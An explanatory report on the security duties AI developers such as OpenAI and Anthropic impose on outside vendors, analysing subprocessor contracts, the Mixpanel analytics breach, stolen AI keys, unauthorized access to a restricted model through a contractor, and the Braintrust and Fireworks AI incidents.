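# Security requirements that AI developers place on outside vendors

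## What AI developers buy from outside firms, and what those firms hold

An AI developer is a company that builds AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. Developers buy computing power, training data, software, customer support and much else from outside firms, or vendors (contracts also call them "suppliers" or "partners"). A security requirement is a binding duty on a vendor to maintain a stated protection, such as encrypting the developer's data or limiting who can open it. Developers write these requirements into their contracts because vendors often hold things that an intruder would otherwise have to steal from the developer.

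Several incidents since November 2025 began at a vendor. Anthropic warned investors more generally in its IPO prospectus that hackers could reach information about its finances and models, as well as users' personal data, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Other companies also hold some of this information.

### What a vendor can hold

The best public evidence of who supplies AI developers is the lists they publish to tell business customers which other firms will handle their data. OpenAI's *Sub-processor list* (2026), last updated on 9 July, lists 19 outside firms and the purpose of each. Anthropic's list had 20 that month, according to a copy on ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' published terms. Amazon, Cloudflare, Google, Intercom, Microsoft and WorkOS are on both lists, so a serious failure at any of them could affect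 both developers at once.

A subprocessor is a firm that a supplier hires and that handles the buyer's data, so which firms count as subprocessors depends on who the buyer is. For a bank that uses ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI is the supplier, and Okta, which runs OpenAI's user logins, is a subprocessor. For OpenAI, Okta is a vendor, and a subprocessor is a firm that Okta hires and that handles OpenAI's data.

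Many of the firms on the two lists hold personal data. Analytics firms record how people use a website, and support firms see whatever a user writes in a complaint. In November 2025, an intruder copied data about some OpenAI users from Mixpanel, an analytics firm. How much data a firm holds depends on what the developer sends it. OpenAI states that its support vendors receive customer data only when the customer chooses to share it in a support case, and that its moderation platform keeps samples of flagged content only while the review lasts. Both are examples of data minimisation, which means sending or keeping only the data a purpose needs. Minimisation is limited when the service itself requires sensitive data. For example, Persona and Yoti verify identities for Anthropic's consumer products, which usually involves an identity document or a picture of a face.

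Data-labelling firms hire people, often specialists such as doctors or programmers, to write and grade the examples from which models learn. The firms hold these examples, which are valuable because nobody else has them. They also hold the instructions to graders, which may be worth even more to a competitor because they reveal what the developer is trying to teach its model and how it tells a good answer from a bad one. A breach at Mercor, one such firm, began with tampered software from further up the supply chain.

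Other vendors hold credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that let a person or program into a system. OpenAI (2024) explains, in the security measures it promises business customers, that an outside service manages customers' identities so that OpenAI does not store their passwords itself. Okta is the identity service on the current list. A hosting service runs a developer's program, which needs keys to reach databases and other services. A monitoring tool such as Sentry, which Anthropic lists for error handling, collects reports from programs that fail, and these reports can accidentally include a key. Such a vendor may be the easiest way into a developer's systems even if it holds hardly any data worth stealing.

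Some outsiders use a model before its developer releases it. They include contractors who grade its answers and firms that test for dangerous abilities, such as Irregular, which tests how well models can hack. They normally send requests to the model through an account, without receiving a copy of it, and the developer can withdraw their access.

Cloud providers are in a different position because they can hold the model itself. A trained model is made up of learned numbers called weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. A model runs only on machines that have its weights in memory, so a developer that runs its model on rented machines has to put the weights on them. OpenAI lists six firms for cloud infrastructure: Microsoft, CoreWeave, Oracle, Google, Amazon and Cerebras. Anthropic lists Google, Amazon and Microsoft, plus a Palantir service for its government product. The lists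 don't specify which of these firms hold weights, or for which models, but any firm that runs a model must hold its weights. A developer can't revoke a stolen copy of the weights the way it can revoke access to an account.

These holdings overlap. A cloud provider that runs a model also processes people's conversations with it and may store the keys to other systems. Mercor and Irregular are on neither list because the lists cover only firms that handle the developers' customer data. The lists therefore omit some of the firms that hold the most sensitive material.

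### Why developers buy these services

AI developers buy computing from outside firms mostly because they need so much of it and need it quickly. Anthropic started in 2021 and rented machines it had no time to build. In 2025 it spent $7.33 billion of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses on computing and cloud capacity to train and run its models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Its revenue that year was just under $4.6 billion. By 30 September 2026 it had committed to about $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to the revised prospectus quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Anthropic also told investors that it competes for capacity with much richer companies, many of which own data centres and design their own chips.

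Some cloud providers are also sales channels and competitors for the AI developers they supply. In 2025, 47% of Anthropic's sales went through Amazon and Google, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic also warned that the large cloud providers sell competing models and might favour them in pricing or in access to computing capacity. This probably matters a good deal for security terms. A developer can tell a small analytics firm to accept its conditions or lose the contract, but it can't as easily say that to a company that supplies its computers and brings in a large part of its sales. If so, developers have the least bargaining power with the vendors that may hold their model weights.

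Developers' reasons for buying the smaller services can only be inferred from the lists. Some vendors supply labour. TaskUs handles support and content moderation for OpenAI from the Philippines, and Nutun handles user support for Anthropic from South Africa. Others supply a specialist service that is their main product, such as fraud detection (Sift, Arkose Labs) or text-to-speech (ElevenLabs). Developers buy model testing partly for its independence, which their own staff cannot supply. Buying can also improve security, because a firm that specialises in logins may well guard passwords better than a developer would.

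Developers also rely on much software that they do not buy in the ordinary sense. A software dependency is code written by others that a program needs to run, and programs often download it automatically. Much of this code is free, and volunteers maintain some of it. The user accepts a licence that typically disclaims any warranty, and often no vendor has agreed to a security requirement.

### What developers promise their own customers

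AI developers' promises to their customers set a minimum for what they must require of vendors. Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum*, the privacy contract for its business customers, commits it to sign a contract with every subprocessor that imposes data protection duties "substantially as protective" as its own. OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, makes a similar commitment but requires the duties to be "comparable". Terms like these, which oblige a firm to put equivalent duties on its own suppliers, are called flow-down clauses. Both developers also accept liability for what their subprocessors do, subject to the liability limits in the main agreement.

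Anthropic promises to encrypt stored data, require a second login factor on every system that processes customer data, require passwords of at least 16 characters, and have outside experts try to break into its systems once a year. It also promises least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access its task needs. The flow-down clause applies these duties to subprocessors such as Intercom and Sentry only as far as they suit the service each one provides, so a customer can't easily tell which duties apply. The addendum implies that a contract with Sentry exists but doesn't give its terms.

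When OpenAI adds a subprocessor, its customers have 30 days to object. If the parties find no solution, either side may end the agreement, with a refund of prepaid fees. Anthropic's customers have 15 days to object and must give a reasonable privacy or security ground. The two sides then look for a solution in good faith, but Anthropic's subprocessor clause includes no similar right to end the agreement.

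Anthropic promises to tell customers about a breach within 48 hours of becoming aware of it, while OpenAI promises only to do so "without undue delay". OpenAI's wording is broader, however, in what it counts as a breach. Its definition extends to data that its subprocessors, or other third parties acting for it, store or process, while Anthropic's refers to a breach of "Anthropic's security". On a literal reading, Anthropic's 48-hour deadline might not apply to a break-in at a support vendor, although a customer could argue that Anthropic's liability for its subprocessors supports a broader reading.

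Neither deadline starts to run until the developer knows about the incident. If a vendor waits three weeks to report an incident, customers hear about it three weeks late, and the developer may still meet its own deadline. The value of the developer's promise to its customers therefore depends on the notice period in the vendor's contract, which is the time a vendor has to tell the developer about an incident after becoming aware of it.

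OpenAI and Anthropic both offer audit reports as evidence of their own security. OpenAI names the SOC 2 Type 2 report, in which an outside auditor examines whether a firm's stated controls worked over a period, often six months or a year. The auditor tests only the controls in the firm's own description, and only for the systems that description covers. A Type 1 report covers only the design of the controls on a single date. OpenAI promises that its security team formally assesses all third parties, and Anthropic promises periodic risk assessments of its vendors. Neither developer states in these documents what result a vendor needs to pass.

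These contracts deal almost entirely with customers' data. Customers have no similar promise about what a labelling firm does with training data or how a test firm guards its access to an unreleased model. Some checklists are broader. *G.3 Manage suppliers* in P-SSCRM, a framework of controls for software supply chains, lists AI models, along with information and applications, among the things suppliers should protect. Such a framework binds a vendor only if the developer writes it into its contract with that vendor.

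### Three ways a vendor's failure reaches the developer

In the simplest case, an intruder steals data that a vendor holds. The intruder never touches the developer's systems, and the developer may learn of the theft only from the vendor. The vendor and its customer may still share responsibility. In the thefts from customers of Snowflake, a data-storage company, the attackers logged in with accounts they had stolen from those customers. Data minimisation is the most dependable protection, because an intruder cannot steal data from a vendor that never received it.

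An intruder can also use the vendor's access to a customer's systems. More than a decade ago, attackers entered the American retailer Target through a vendor's network connection. Today the access is more often a key or token. Least privilege limits the damage, but companies are slow to apply it. According to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, third parties took almost eight months to fix half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions found in their cloud systems.

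Finally, a vendor can pass on tampered software. In the SolarWinds case, intruders hid a back door in a product, and customers installed it as a routine update. This kind of attack can work even if the vendor holds none of the developer's data or keys, because the code runs inside the developer's systems with whatever access the program already has. Attackers can compromise a vendor in the same way, through the software it depends on.

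Incidents often combine these routes. For example, attackers took access tokens from Salesloft, whose Drift product plugs into the customer-records service Salesforce, and used them to copy Salesloft customers' data out of Salesforce. Each customer had a contract with both firms. A strict duty on Salesforce to protect its own servers would have done little to prevent the theft, because the attackers used genuine tokens.

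### How common such breaches are

In Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026), 48% of breaches involved a third party, up from 30% the year before. The report covers more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries, and Verizon counts an event as a breach only if someone unauthorised has demonstrably obtained data. Police forces, forensic firms, law firms and insurers supply some of the cases.

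Verizon defines third-party involvement much like the three routes above, but also counts breaches in which attackers exploited an ordinary flaw in a product the victim had bought, even if the vendor had long since published a fix. Leaving aside staff errors and insider misuse, attackers got in through such flaws in 31% of breaches, and Verizon includes most of the simple cases in the third-party total. A large part of the 48% is therefore probably a poor measure of how well vendors protect their customers' data or keys.

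The rise from 30% may also be partly due to a change in method. For this edition, Verizon added contributors and collected far more cases in bulk from large public extortion campaigns, and several of the year's best-known campaigns ran through a shared provider. The share also varies widely by industry, from 32% in healthcare to 61% in manufacturing, and Verizon has no separate category for AI developers. The edition doesn't cover the incidents that drew attention to AI developers' vendors, because its collection period ended on 31 October 2025, days before the intrusion at Mixpanel.

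## Data held by a vendor: the Mixpanel incident

Mixpanel sells web analytics software, which records what people do on a website or in an app so that the site or app's owner can see which features they use and where they give up. The owner adds Mixpanel's code to its pages. When a visitor opens a page or presses a button, the code sends Mixpanel a record of the event with some details about the visitor. Mixpanel stores these records on its servers, and the owner's staff can log in to search, chart or export them.

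OpenAI used Mixpanel on platform.openai.com, the website where customers manage their use of its API. The API lets a customer's program send requests to a model without going through ChatGPT. In November 2025 an intruder copied some of Mixpanel's records about these customers.

### How the data got out

Mixpanel detected a smishing campaign on 8 November 2025, according to its *Our response to a recent security incident*. Smishing is phishing by text message, in which an attacker poses as a trusted sender to get a login or another secret. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) gives 9 November as the day Mixpanel became aware of an attacker who had got into part of its systems and exported a dataset. Both dates can be right, since Mixpanel may have spotted the texts a day before it found that one had succeeded.

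Neither company has explained whose login the attacker captured. Mixpanel reset all its employees' passwords, which suggests that a text message tricked an employee. EFF, an American digital-rights group, complained that Mixpanel's announcement was too opaque for reporters to establish how many people were affected, whether the hackers demanded a ransom, or whether staff accounts had standard protections. Those protections matter most for judging what a stricter contract could have done. If employees could log in with only a password, an ordinary requirement for a second login factor might have stopped the attack. If they already used codes from a phone, OpenAI would have needed to ask for something stronger, such as physical security keys, because a fake login page can collect a code as easily as a password.

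Mixpanel ended all active sessions, replaced the compromised credentials, hired an outside forensics firm and reviewed its login and export logs. It told OpenAI that it was investigating, but OpenAI doesn't say when. Mixpanel gave OpenAI the affected dataset on 25 November, and OpenAI published its account the next day.

Mixpanel handed the dataset to OpenAI 16 days after discovering the attacker. OpenAI may have known about the intrusion for much of that time without knowing whom to warn, since it probably needed the dataset or Mixpanel's logs to tell which records the attacker had copied. A contractual deadline for the vendor's first alert would not shorten this kind of wait.

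### What the attacker took

The export may have included users' names, email addresses, approximate locations, operating systems, browsers, referring websites, and organisation or user IDs. OpenAI found that the export did not include chats, API requests, passwords, API keys, payment details, government IDs or the tokens that keep a user logged in, so it didn't advise anyone to reset a password or replace a key. OpenAI did not say how many users were affected, but Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Mixpanel Face Class Action Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2025) put the number in the thousands.

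In the first version of its announcement, part of which survives in OODA Loop's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident*, OpenAI said that users of ChatGPT and other products "were not impacted". TechRadar's *OpenAI apologizes for big Mixpanel data breach that exposed emails and more* repeated this. On 19 December OpenAI corrected the announcement to say that the incident had also affected a limited number of ChatGPT users who had submitted help-centre tickets or logged in to the API website.

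OpenAI added that it had identified and notified these people along with everyone else. If so, the mistake was in the public description, not the investigation. It could still have done harm, because for 23 days a ChatGPT user who checked OpenAI's warning against its website would have had good reason to think the warning was fake. The correction also means that Mixpanel had received data about some people who had only asked for help with ChatGPT. OpenAI hasn't explained how that happened.

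### Why names, emails and account IDs help phishing

None of the stolen fields gives access to an account. A thief would mainly use them to write convincing phishing messages, which OpenAI warned users to expect.

Someone who sends a fake OpenAI notice to random addresses will mostly reach people who have no OpenAI account and ignore it. The addresses in this dataset all came from OpenAI's users, and the thief can greet each of them by name. The thief can also include the organisation ID, which outsiders don't normally know. A suspicious recipient who finds the same ID in their account settings may take the match as proof that OpenAI sent the message. The thief can use the other fields to make up a security alert about, for example, a sign-in from Chrome on a Mac in Denver. A recipient who uses Chrome on a Mac in Denver may find it plausible enough to click.

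A phishing message could link to a copy of the login page or ask for an API key, which would let the thief use OpenAI's models at the customer's expense. The theft of fairly harmless data can thus lead to the theft of credentials that Mixpanel never held. OpenAI reminded users that it doesn't ask for passwords, API keys or verification codes by email, text or chat, and recommended that they turn on multi-factor authentication.

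Experts fall for such messages too. Troy Hunt runs Have I Been Pwned, a site where people check whether a breach has exposed their data. According to EFF, in 2025 he entered his login for Mailchimp, a mailing-list service, on a phishing page while jet-lagged, and the attacker exported his blog's mailing list.

### What OpenAI did and promised

OpenAI removed Mixpanel from its production services, reviewed the dataset, began notifying the affected users and organisations, and then stopped using Mixpanel altogether. Ending a vendor relationship stops the vendor from receiving more data, but it doesn't undo the exposure of data that an attacker has already copied.

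OpenAI also announced wider security reviews of its vendors and said it was "elevating security requirements for all partners and vendors". On its face, this promise covers support contractors and the cloud providers that run OpenAI's models as well as analytics companies. But OpenAI didn't name any requirements, set a date, or say whether it would reopen existing contracts or only change new ones, so almost any tightening would satisfy the promise.

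### Other Mixpanel customers

Mixpanel said "a limited number" of its customers were affected but didn't name them. According to teiss' *OpenAI notifies API customers of data exposure linked to Mixpanel breach*, some users reported that CoinTracker, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings and taxes, was also affected. The CoinTracker data may have included users' device details and limited information on how many transactions they had made.

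The largest claim about the incident is disputed. In December 2025 Pornhub told users that hackers had used access through Mixpanel to extract data about some of them, according to The Record's *Millions impacted by PornHub, SoundCloud data breaches*. The hacking group ShinyHunters said it was extorting Pornhub with more than 201 million records about paying members. Mixpanel replied that it did not believe the data came from its November incident. Its statement in TechNadu's *Pornhub Premium User Data Exposed Allegedly Due to Third-Party Mixpanel Breach* said that a legitimate employee account at Pornhub's parent company had last accessed the data in 2023. EFF treats the link to Mixpanel as fact, but the public evidence is inconclusive.

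Either way, the case shows why a customer that ends a contract with a vendor also has to make sure the vendor deletes the data it holds. According to EFF, Pornhub had not worked with Mixpanel since 2021. If that date and Mixpanel's are both right, the records were still available about two years later.

That same week, the music service SoundCloud disclosed a data theft that affected about a fifth of its users, or roughly 40 million people. It blamed "an ancillary service dashboard" without naming Mixpanel, so it's unclear whether the two incidents are related.

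### Whose breach was it?

"This was not a breach of OpenAI's systems," OpenAI wrote. The public evidence supports this as a statement about where the intrusion happened. The stolen fields are what one would expect an analytics firm to hold, although no outside investigator has published a check of OpenAI's account. Because the intruder got into systems that Mixpanel ran, OpenAI's main job was to find out who was in the dataset and warn them. If its own systems had been breached, OpenAI would have had to hunt for the intruder there and quite possibly tell users to change their passwords and keys.

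The intrusion happened in Mixpanel's systems, but OpenAI chose Mixpanel, added its code to OpenAI's pages and controlled what the code sent. Mixpanel tells customers in its privacy guide that "you determine what enters the system". Although it has an interest in saying so, the technical details support the claim. Mixpanel's code collects some properties by default, and Mixpanel works out a visitor's location from their internet address unless the customer turns this off, but neither gives it the visitor's name or email address. OpenAI had therefore probably set its website to send those fields, which are the most useful for phishing.

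A company can expose data through an analytics tool without any intruder. According to EFF, Blue Shield of California, a health insurer, misconfigured Google Analytics on its website and shared 4.7 million people's health data with Google over nearly three years. Requirements on Google's security would not have prevented this, because the mistake was in Blue Shield's own setup.

It is also unclear who has to answer to the users. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a "controller" decides why and how to use personal data, and a "processor" handles it on the controller's behalf. In *Protecting User Data*, a help page for customers, Mixpanel describes itself as the processor and the customer as the controller, and adds: "Your end user's data is your responsibility." This oversimplifies the law, because processors have security duties of their own, but it does show that Mixpanel doesn't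 consider itself responsible for the choice of data.

OpenAI's data processing addendum covers breaches at subprocessors as well as breaches of OpenAI's own systems. It may not cover a repeat of the Mixpanel incident, though, because the names and emails on API accounts might not count as customer data under the addendum.

An American court had a chance to consider the question, but the case ended first. On 1 December 2025 Jon Woodard, a Californian, filed a proposed class action against OpenAI and Mixpanel for failing to protect users' data. He asked for damages and an order requiring better security. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, OpenAI asked the court to send the claims to individual arbitration, a private process that its terms of use require, and Mixpanel asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that the plaintiffs were OpenAI's customers, not Mixpanel's.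 The plaintiffs dropped the case before answering either motion. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI User Drops Privacy Class Action Over Mixpanel Data Breach* (2026) reports that the dismissal was without prejudice, so Woodard can sue again.

If both arguments had succeeded, a user would have had no claim against the firm that lost the data and only a private claim against the firm that sent it. Amplitude, an analytics vendor that competes with Mixpanel, had more success in a case brought by users of the delivery service DoorDash. The court let Amplitude rely on the arbitration clause in DoorDash's terms even though Amplitude had never signed them, according to Midpage's *Atkins v. Amplitude, Inc*. The court did accept that the users had alleged a real privacy injury, which is often difficult to do in such cases.

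No regulator appears to have published a finding on the Mixpanel incident.

### Which data web analytics needed

Data minimisation starts with stating what the data is for. OpenAI's stated purpose was to understand how people used its API product and improve its services. A developer can then ask whether that work would suffer without each field, and whether a less revealing version of the field would be enough.

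| Field in the export | Use in web analytics | Less revealing version |
|---|---|---|
| Name | None for counting or comparing visits | Leave it out |
| Email address | None for counting visits; helps staff contact users | Leave it out and contact users from OpenAI's own records |
| City, state and country | Shows where demand is and which languages to support | Country, or nothing |
| Operating system and browser | Shows where a faulty page fails | Keep it |
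| Referring website | Shows how visitors found the site | The site's name, without the full page address |
| Organisation and user IDs | Connect visits by the same person or company | Random identifiers that OpenAI uses only with this vendor |

OpenAI hasn't published what its analysts did with the data, so they may have had uses that aren't in this table. If someone at OpenAI wanted, for example, to write to every customer who got stuck while setting up an account, they could take the random identifiers from Mixpanel and look up the matching addresses on OpenAI's own servers. This would add a step for staff, and OpenAI would have to guard the lookup table.

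Ordinary web analytics evidently works without names and emails. Mixpanel tells customers that it doesn't need to know "any identifying information about users (like email or phone number)", only that the same user ID performed a set of events. This advice seems to be older than the incident, since an earlier version of the page gave it in almost the same words. Google is stricter and forbids customers to send Google Analytics anything that Google could recognise as identifying a person, including email addresses, according to its *Best practices to avoid sending Personally Identifiable Information (PII)*.

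Mixpanel suggests replacing an ID with a hash, a scrambled version that a fixed formula produces. The same ID always produces the same hash, so the company can still connect a user's visits. But if a company hashes email addresses with a well-known formula, a thief can run a list of known addresses through that formula and look for matches. This doesn't work on a random identifier, because it isn't computed from the address. If the company also uses a different set of identifiers for each vendor, a thief can't combine two vendors' files by matching the IDs.

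With these changes, a typical row in the stolen file would have described visitor 48213, in the United States, using Chrome on Windows, who arrived from a search engine. The file would have been close to useless for mass phishing, because it would have contained no email addresses, and no names or account IDs to make the messages convincing. To match the rows to email addresses, the thief would also have had to break into OpenAI and steal the lookup table. Some risk would have remained, because an unusual browser in a small country, or a referring site that belongs to one company, can still point to a particular customer.

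OpenAI could have made all these changes without Mixpanel's agreement, and they would have worked regardless of how secure Mixpanel was. OpenAI's November announcement covered what vendors must do but did not mention sending them less data.

The same approach does much less for vendors whose work depends on identifying people, because a firm can't check someone's identity using only a random number. In September 2025, according to EFF, a breach at an outside support provider exposed the names, selfies and identity documents of users of the messaging app Discord, which had collected some of this material to check ages. A developer that uses an identity-checking firm can limit how long the firm keeps each document, but the user depends on the firm's security while the firm has it.

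## Access held by a vendor: keys, accounts and restricted models

A developer that sends a vendor no data can still be exposed if the vendor has a key to where the data is stored. Delegated access is permission for a vendor's staff or programs to use a system that the developer controls or pays for. The developer usually grants it through a credential, such as an account for a contractor who grades a model's answers or a key to a storage folder. Some vendors also store keys to other companies' services. A testing service, for example, needs a customer's OpenAI key to send test questions to OpenAI's models.

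### How stolen access differs from stolen data

When an intruder copies a vendor's records, as at Mixpanel, the harm depends on what the records contain, and nobody can take the copies back. A stolen credential can expose data the vendor never received, or data the developer adds after the theft. But the developer can cancel the credential, so the damage depends heavily on how quickly someone notices the theft.

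An intruder who uses a vendor's valid credentials can be hard to detect because they look like the vendor. In October 2026 someone used a vendor's credentials to copy drivers' data from Uber's cloud storage. According to ITPro's *Thousands of driver's licenses exposed in Uber data breach*, Uber told Iowa's attorney general that alerting was switched on but no alert went off, partly because the credentials were valid.

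Access can also be worth stealing for its own sake. In "LLMjacking", criminals run AI models on someone else's account or resell the access, and the account's owner gets the bill. Researchers at Google and its security firm Mandiant found bills of up to $1 million, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026). One reseller offered unlimited use of the most advanced models for about $60 a month, while comparable legitimate subscriptions cost $100 to $250. Google's researchers think the reseller could profit at that price only by using stolen keys.

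This market probably helps explain a wave of break-ins in autumn 2026. The security firm Wiz counted at least 14 platforms for building or hosting AI applications that reported incidents between October and early November, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). Wiz did not find a common flaw or enough evidence to blame a single group. At many of these platforms, the attackers targeted environment variables, which are settings that a hosting service passes to a customer's program and which often contain the customer's keys.

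Railway, a hosting service, estimated that thieves ran up $740,000 in charges on its customers' AI keys, according to iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys*. Amazon and Google began issuing refunds, OpenAI was reviewing claims case by case, and OpenRouter, which resells access to many models, kept to its no-refund policy. Railway promised to cover any charges the providers did not refund.

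### Controls on vendor credentials

To apply least privilege, the developer writes down what the vendor has to do, works out which files or functions that requires, and issues a credential that opens only those. If each vendor has a separate credential for each job, the developer can cancel one without stopping the rest and can tell from the logs which one an intruder used. Credentials for paid services should also have spending caps, which limit the bill but don't protect data. After a breach at the coding tool OpenCode exposed users' AI keys, Seemant Sehgal of the security firm BreachLock recommended using separate keys for each project and setting spending caps at the AI provider (Global Security Mag, *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges*, 2026).

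Limiting a credential's scope works only if every system that receives the credential checks that scope. At Railway, the intruder stole a credential meant for a few tasks, such as uploading packaged programs, but an internal system accepted it as fully trusted. This exposed Railway's source code, where the intruder found a configuration mistake. The intruder used it to reach a machine with a credential that could decrypt customers' variables, and decrypted the variables of up to about 100,000 workspaces.

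Short-lived keys give a thief less time to use them. The vendor's program proves its identity to the developer's system, receives a key that works for perhaps an hour, and repeats the process when the key expires. In two key thefts that Wiz followed, someone tested each key within 30 minutes, but heavy use began only four and seven days later. The first key was then used to make about 800,000 requests to Amazon's AI service in 30 hours. If both keys had expired after an hour, the thieves could still have tested them but would have had no working key to resell.

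A key that lasts an hour still gives a thief enough time to copy a folder. Short-lived keys also fail if the thief steals whatever the program uses to prove its identity. Shivam's *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* describes a case that the security firm CrowdStrike investigated in May 2026. The attacker had access to a cloud account with a long-term key, obtained temporary credentials and wider permissions, and sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before a rate limit took effect.

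With a network limit, the developer's system accepts a credential only from internet addresses that the vendor has registered. In Wiz's two cases, the first test came from a home internet connection, which such a limit would normally have blocked. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, investigated a stolen token that had no network or rate limits, according to Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms*. The attackers used it to request about 400 database copies in an hour, though Cloudflare didn't confirm that any request succeeded. A network limit doesn't stop an intruder who works from the vendor's machines, because the requests come from a registered address.

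Managed devices protect accounts used by people rather than programs. An employer sets up each computer, controls what software its staff can install and watches for malware. The login system rejects logins from any other machine, which makes a stolen password alone much less useful. A developer that wants to extend this to a vendor's staff has to supply the computers or persuade the vendor to do so. That may be reasonable for a testing firm with 30 employees but expensive for a labelling firm with thousands of part-time graders.

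When an employee leaves a vendor, the vendor has to tell the developer, which then closes the person's account, ends any open sessions and cancels the tokens. The developer relies on the vendor for this notice because it doesn't track the vendor's staff as it does its own. It can reduce this reliance by giving every outside account an expiry date that the vendor must ask to extend. Public reports of the incidents below don't mention a former worker's account, so these cases are poor evidence of how useful this control is.

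A valid login isn't suspicious in itself, so alerts on a vendor's account have to detect departures from that vendor's normal activity, including when and from where it connects and how much it reads or spends. Patient thieves can still keep their activity below the level that triggers an alert. Google's researchers found one group that tested keys with requests too small to set off the victims' alerts.

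A decoy key avoids this problem because nobody has a legitimate reason to use it, so a single use is enough to raise the alarm. HD Moore, a researcher at the security firm Dragos, put unique test keys into requests to AI services and sent each key to only one provider. Attackers used hundreds of the keys, some within hours, and Moore found signs of compromise at three or more hosting providers, according to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*. A developer could put similar keys in the folders it shares with vendors.

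### A restricted model: Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 40 companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that Anthropic considered a general release too dangerous. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarises Bloomberg reporting that a handful of people in a private chat group began using the model on the day it was announced. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group reportedly used that person's access and guessed where to find the model, helped by information that had leaked from the data-labelling firm Mercor.

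In April, Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access to its Mythos model "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had so far found no evidence that the activity went beyond that environment or affected its own systems (Jungco, 2026, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*). The group that claimed access gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which makes its claim credible.

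The reports contain no sign that anyone copied the model's weights or took customer data. The harm came from the use of the model and depended on who was using it. Bloomberg reported that the group had not used Mythos for cyberattacks, but a criminal group with the same access might have. Anthropic could close the access once it knew the group's route, but it couldn't undo anything already done with the model.

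Limiting which models the account could use would probably have helped most. If the contractor's account had given access only to the models assigned to them, and the system had checked this at every request, finding Mythos would not have been enough to use it. Managed devices and network limits could have kept the rest of the group out, assuming they connected from their own computers, but the contractor could still have run requests for them. Short-lived keys would have done little, because someone whose account still works can get a new key. Removing former workers' access would not have helped, since the reports describe a current contractor.

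An alert for any vendor account that used Mythos without an assignment might have caught the group on the first day. The group still had access when Bloomberg published its story, which suggests that Anthropic's monitoring had missed it.

David Lindner, head of information security at the software firm Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people across the 40 companies probably had access. His figure is a guess, but approving access company by company has a real weakness, because a developer that wants to keep a model restricted needs to know which people at each company can use it.

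### A store of customers' keys: Braintrust

Braintrust, which sells a service for testing and monitoring AI systems, stored keys that its customers used to reach AI models. On 4 May 2026, after a report of suspicious behaviour, it discovered that hackers had got into one of its accounts on Amazon's cloud service, AWS. It emailed customers the next day and recommended that all of them replace any organisation-level AI keys they had used with Braintrust, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach*. At that point Braintrust knew of one affected customer, and three more had reported suspicious jumps in their AI usage.

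Braintrust could lock its own account and replace its own secrets, but customers had to cancel their AI keys themselves. A customer who missed the email would have stayed exposed even after Braintrust shut the hackers out. Jaime Blasco, technology chief at Nudge Security, said the service probably held keys for companies such as Box, Cloudflare, Dropbox and Stripe, and called such tools a "credential warehouse". Those companies might have been at risk, but his list is not evidence that any of them lost keys.

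Customers could have limited the damage without Braintrust's help. A testing service needs only enough access to run tests, but an organisation-level key may work for everything the customer does with an AI provider. A separate key with a low spending cap would have been worth much less to a thief. Where the AI provider allows it, restricting keys to Braintrust's network would also have stopped a thief from using them elsewhere, but it would not have stopped an intruder who sent requests from Braintrust's own systems.

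Managing devices and removing people's access when they leave might have helped Braintrust keep the hackers out of its AWS account, depending on how they got in, but neither measure protects a key that a thief has already copied. Short-lived keys would have helped only if Braintrust's service could work without storing a permanent key. Usage alerts evidently helped somewhat, since three customers noticed jumps in usage, but these alerts go off only after the thief has started spending.

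### One vendor, three customers: Fireworks AI

Fireworks AI trains and runs AI models for other companies on computers it manages. On 6 October 2026 it found someone misusing its internal credentials. It first said the intruder had reached only secrets customers had stored for evaluation jobs. According to TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*, Fireworks later said the intruder had also reached account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, datasets and incomplete models. Later that month an attacker got into Fireworks' development machines through the cloud provider that hosted them and reached more customer data.

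Fireworks attributes the attacks to criminals who sell access to AI models. Uber, Cursor and Notion each trace an incident to Fireworks, but no public statement confirms that one intrusion caused all three. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), which compares the companies' notices, reports that by mid-November Fireworks had not explained how the attackers got the first credentials.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
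|---|---|
| 6 October | Fireworks finds someone misusing its internal credentials |
| 7 October | An intruder uses the vendor's credentials to reach Uber's data |
| 9 October | Fireworks tells Uber, which cuts the data connections |
| 24 October | An attacker reaches Fireworks' development machines through its cloud provider |
| 29 October | Cursor's marketplace distributes a tampered extension for about 11 hours |
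| 2 November | Fireworks tells Notion that attackers reached a small set of data |
| 8 November | Fireworks confirms that the data included Notion users' chats |

Uber had created a cloud storage area specifically for the vendor's work, and Uber's cloud security team oversaw it. An intruder took images of driver's licences, along with names, addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers. The credentials the intruder used opened thousands of drivers' records in the storage area. According to Uber, they didn't open any of its other systems, so their narrow scope prevented a wider break-in. Uber could have reduced the loss by giving the vendor one batch of records at a time and deleting each batch after use, if the work allowed it.

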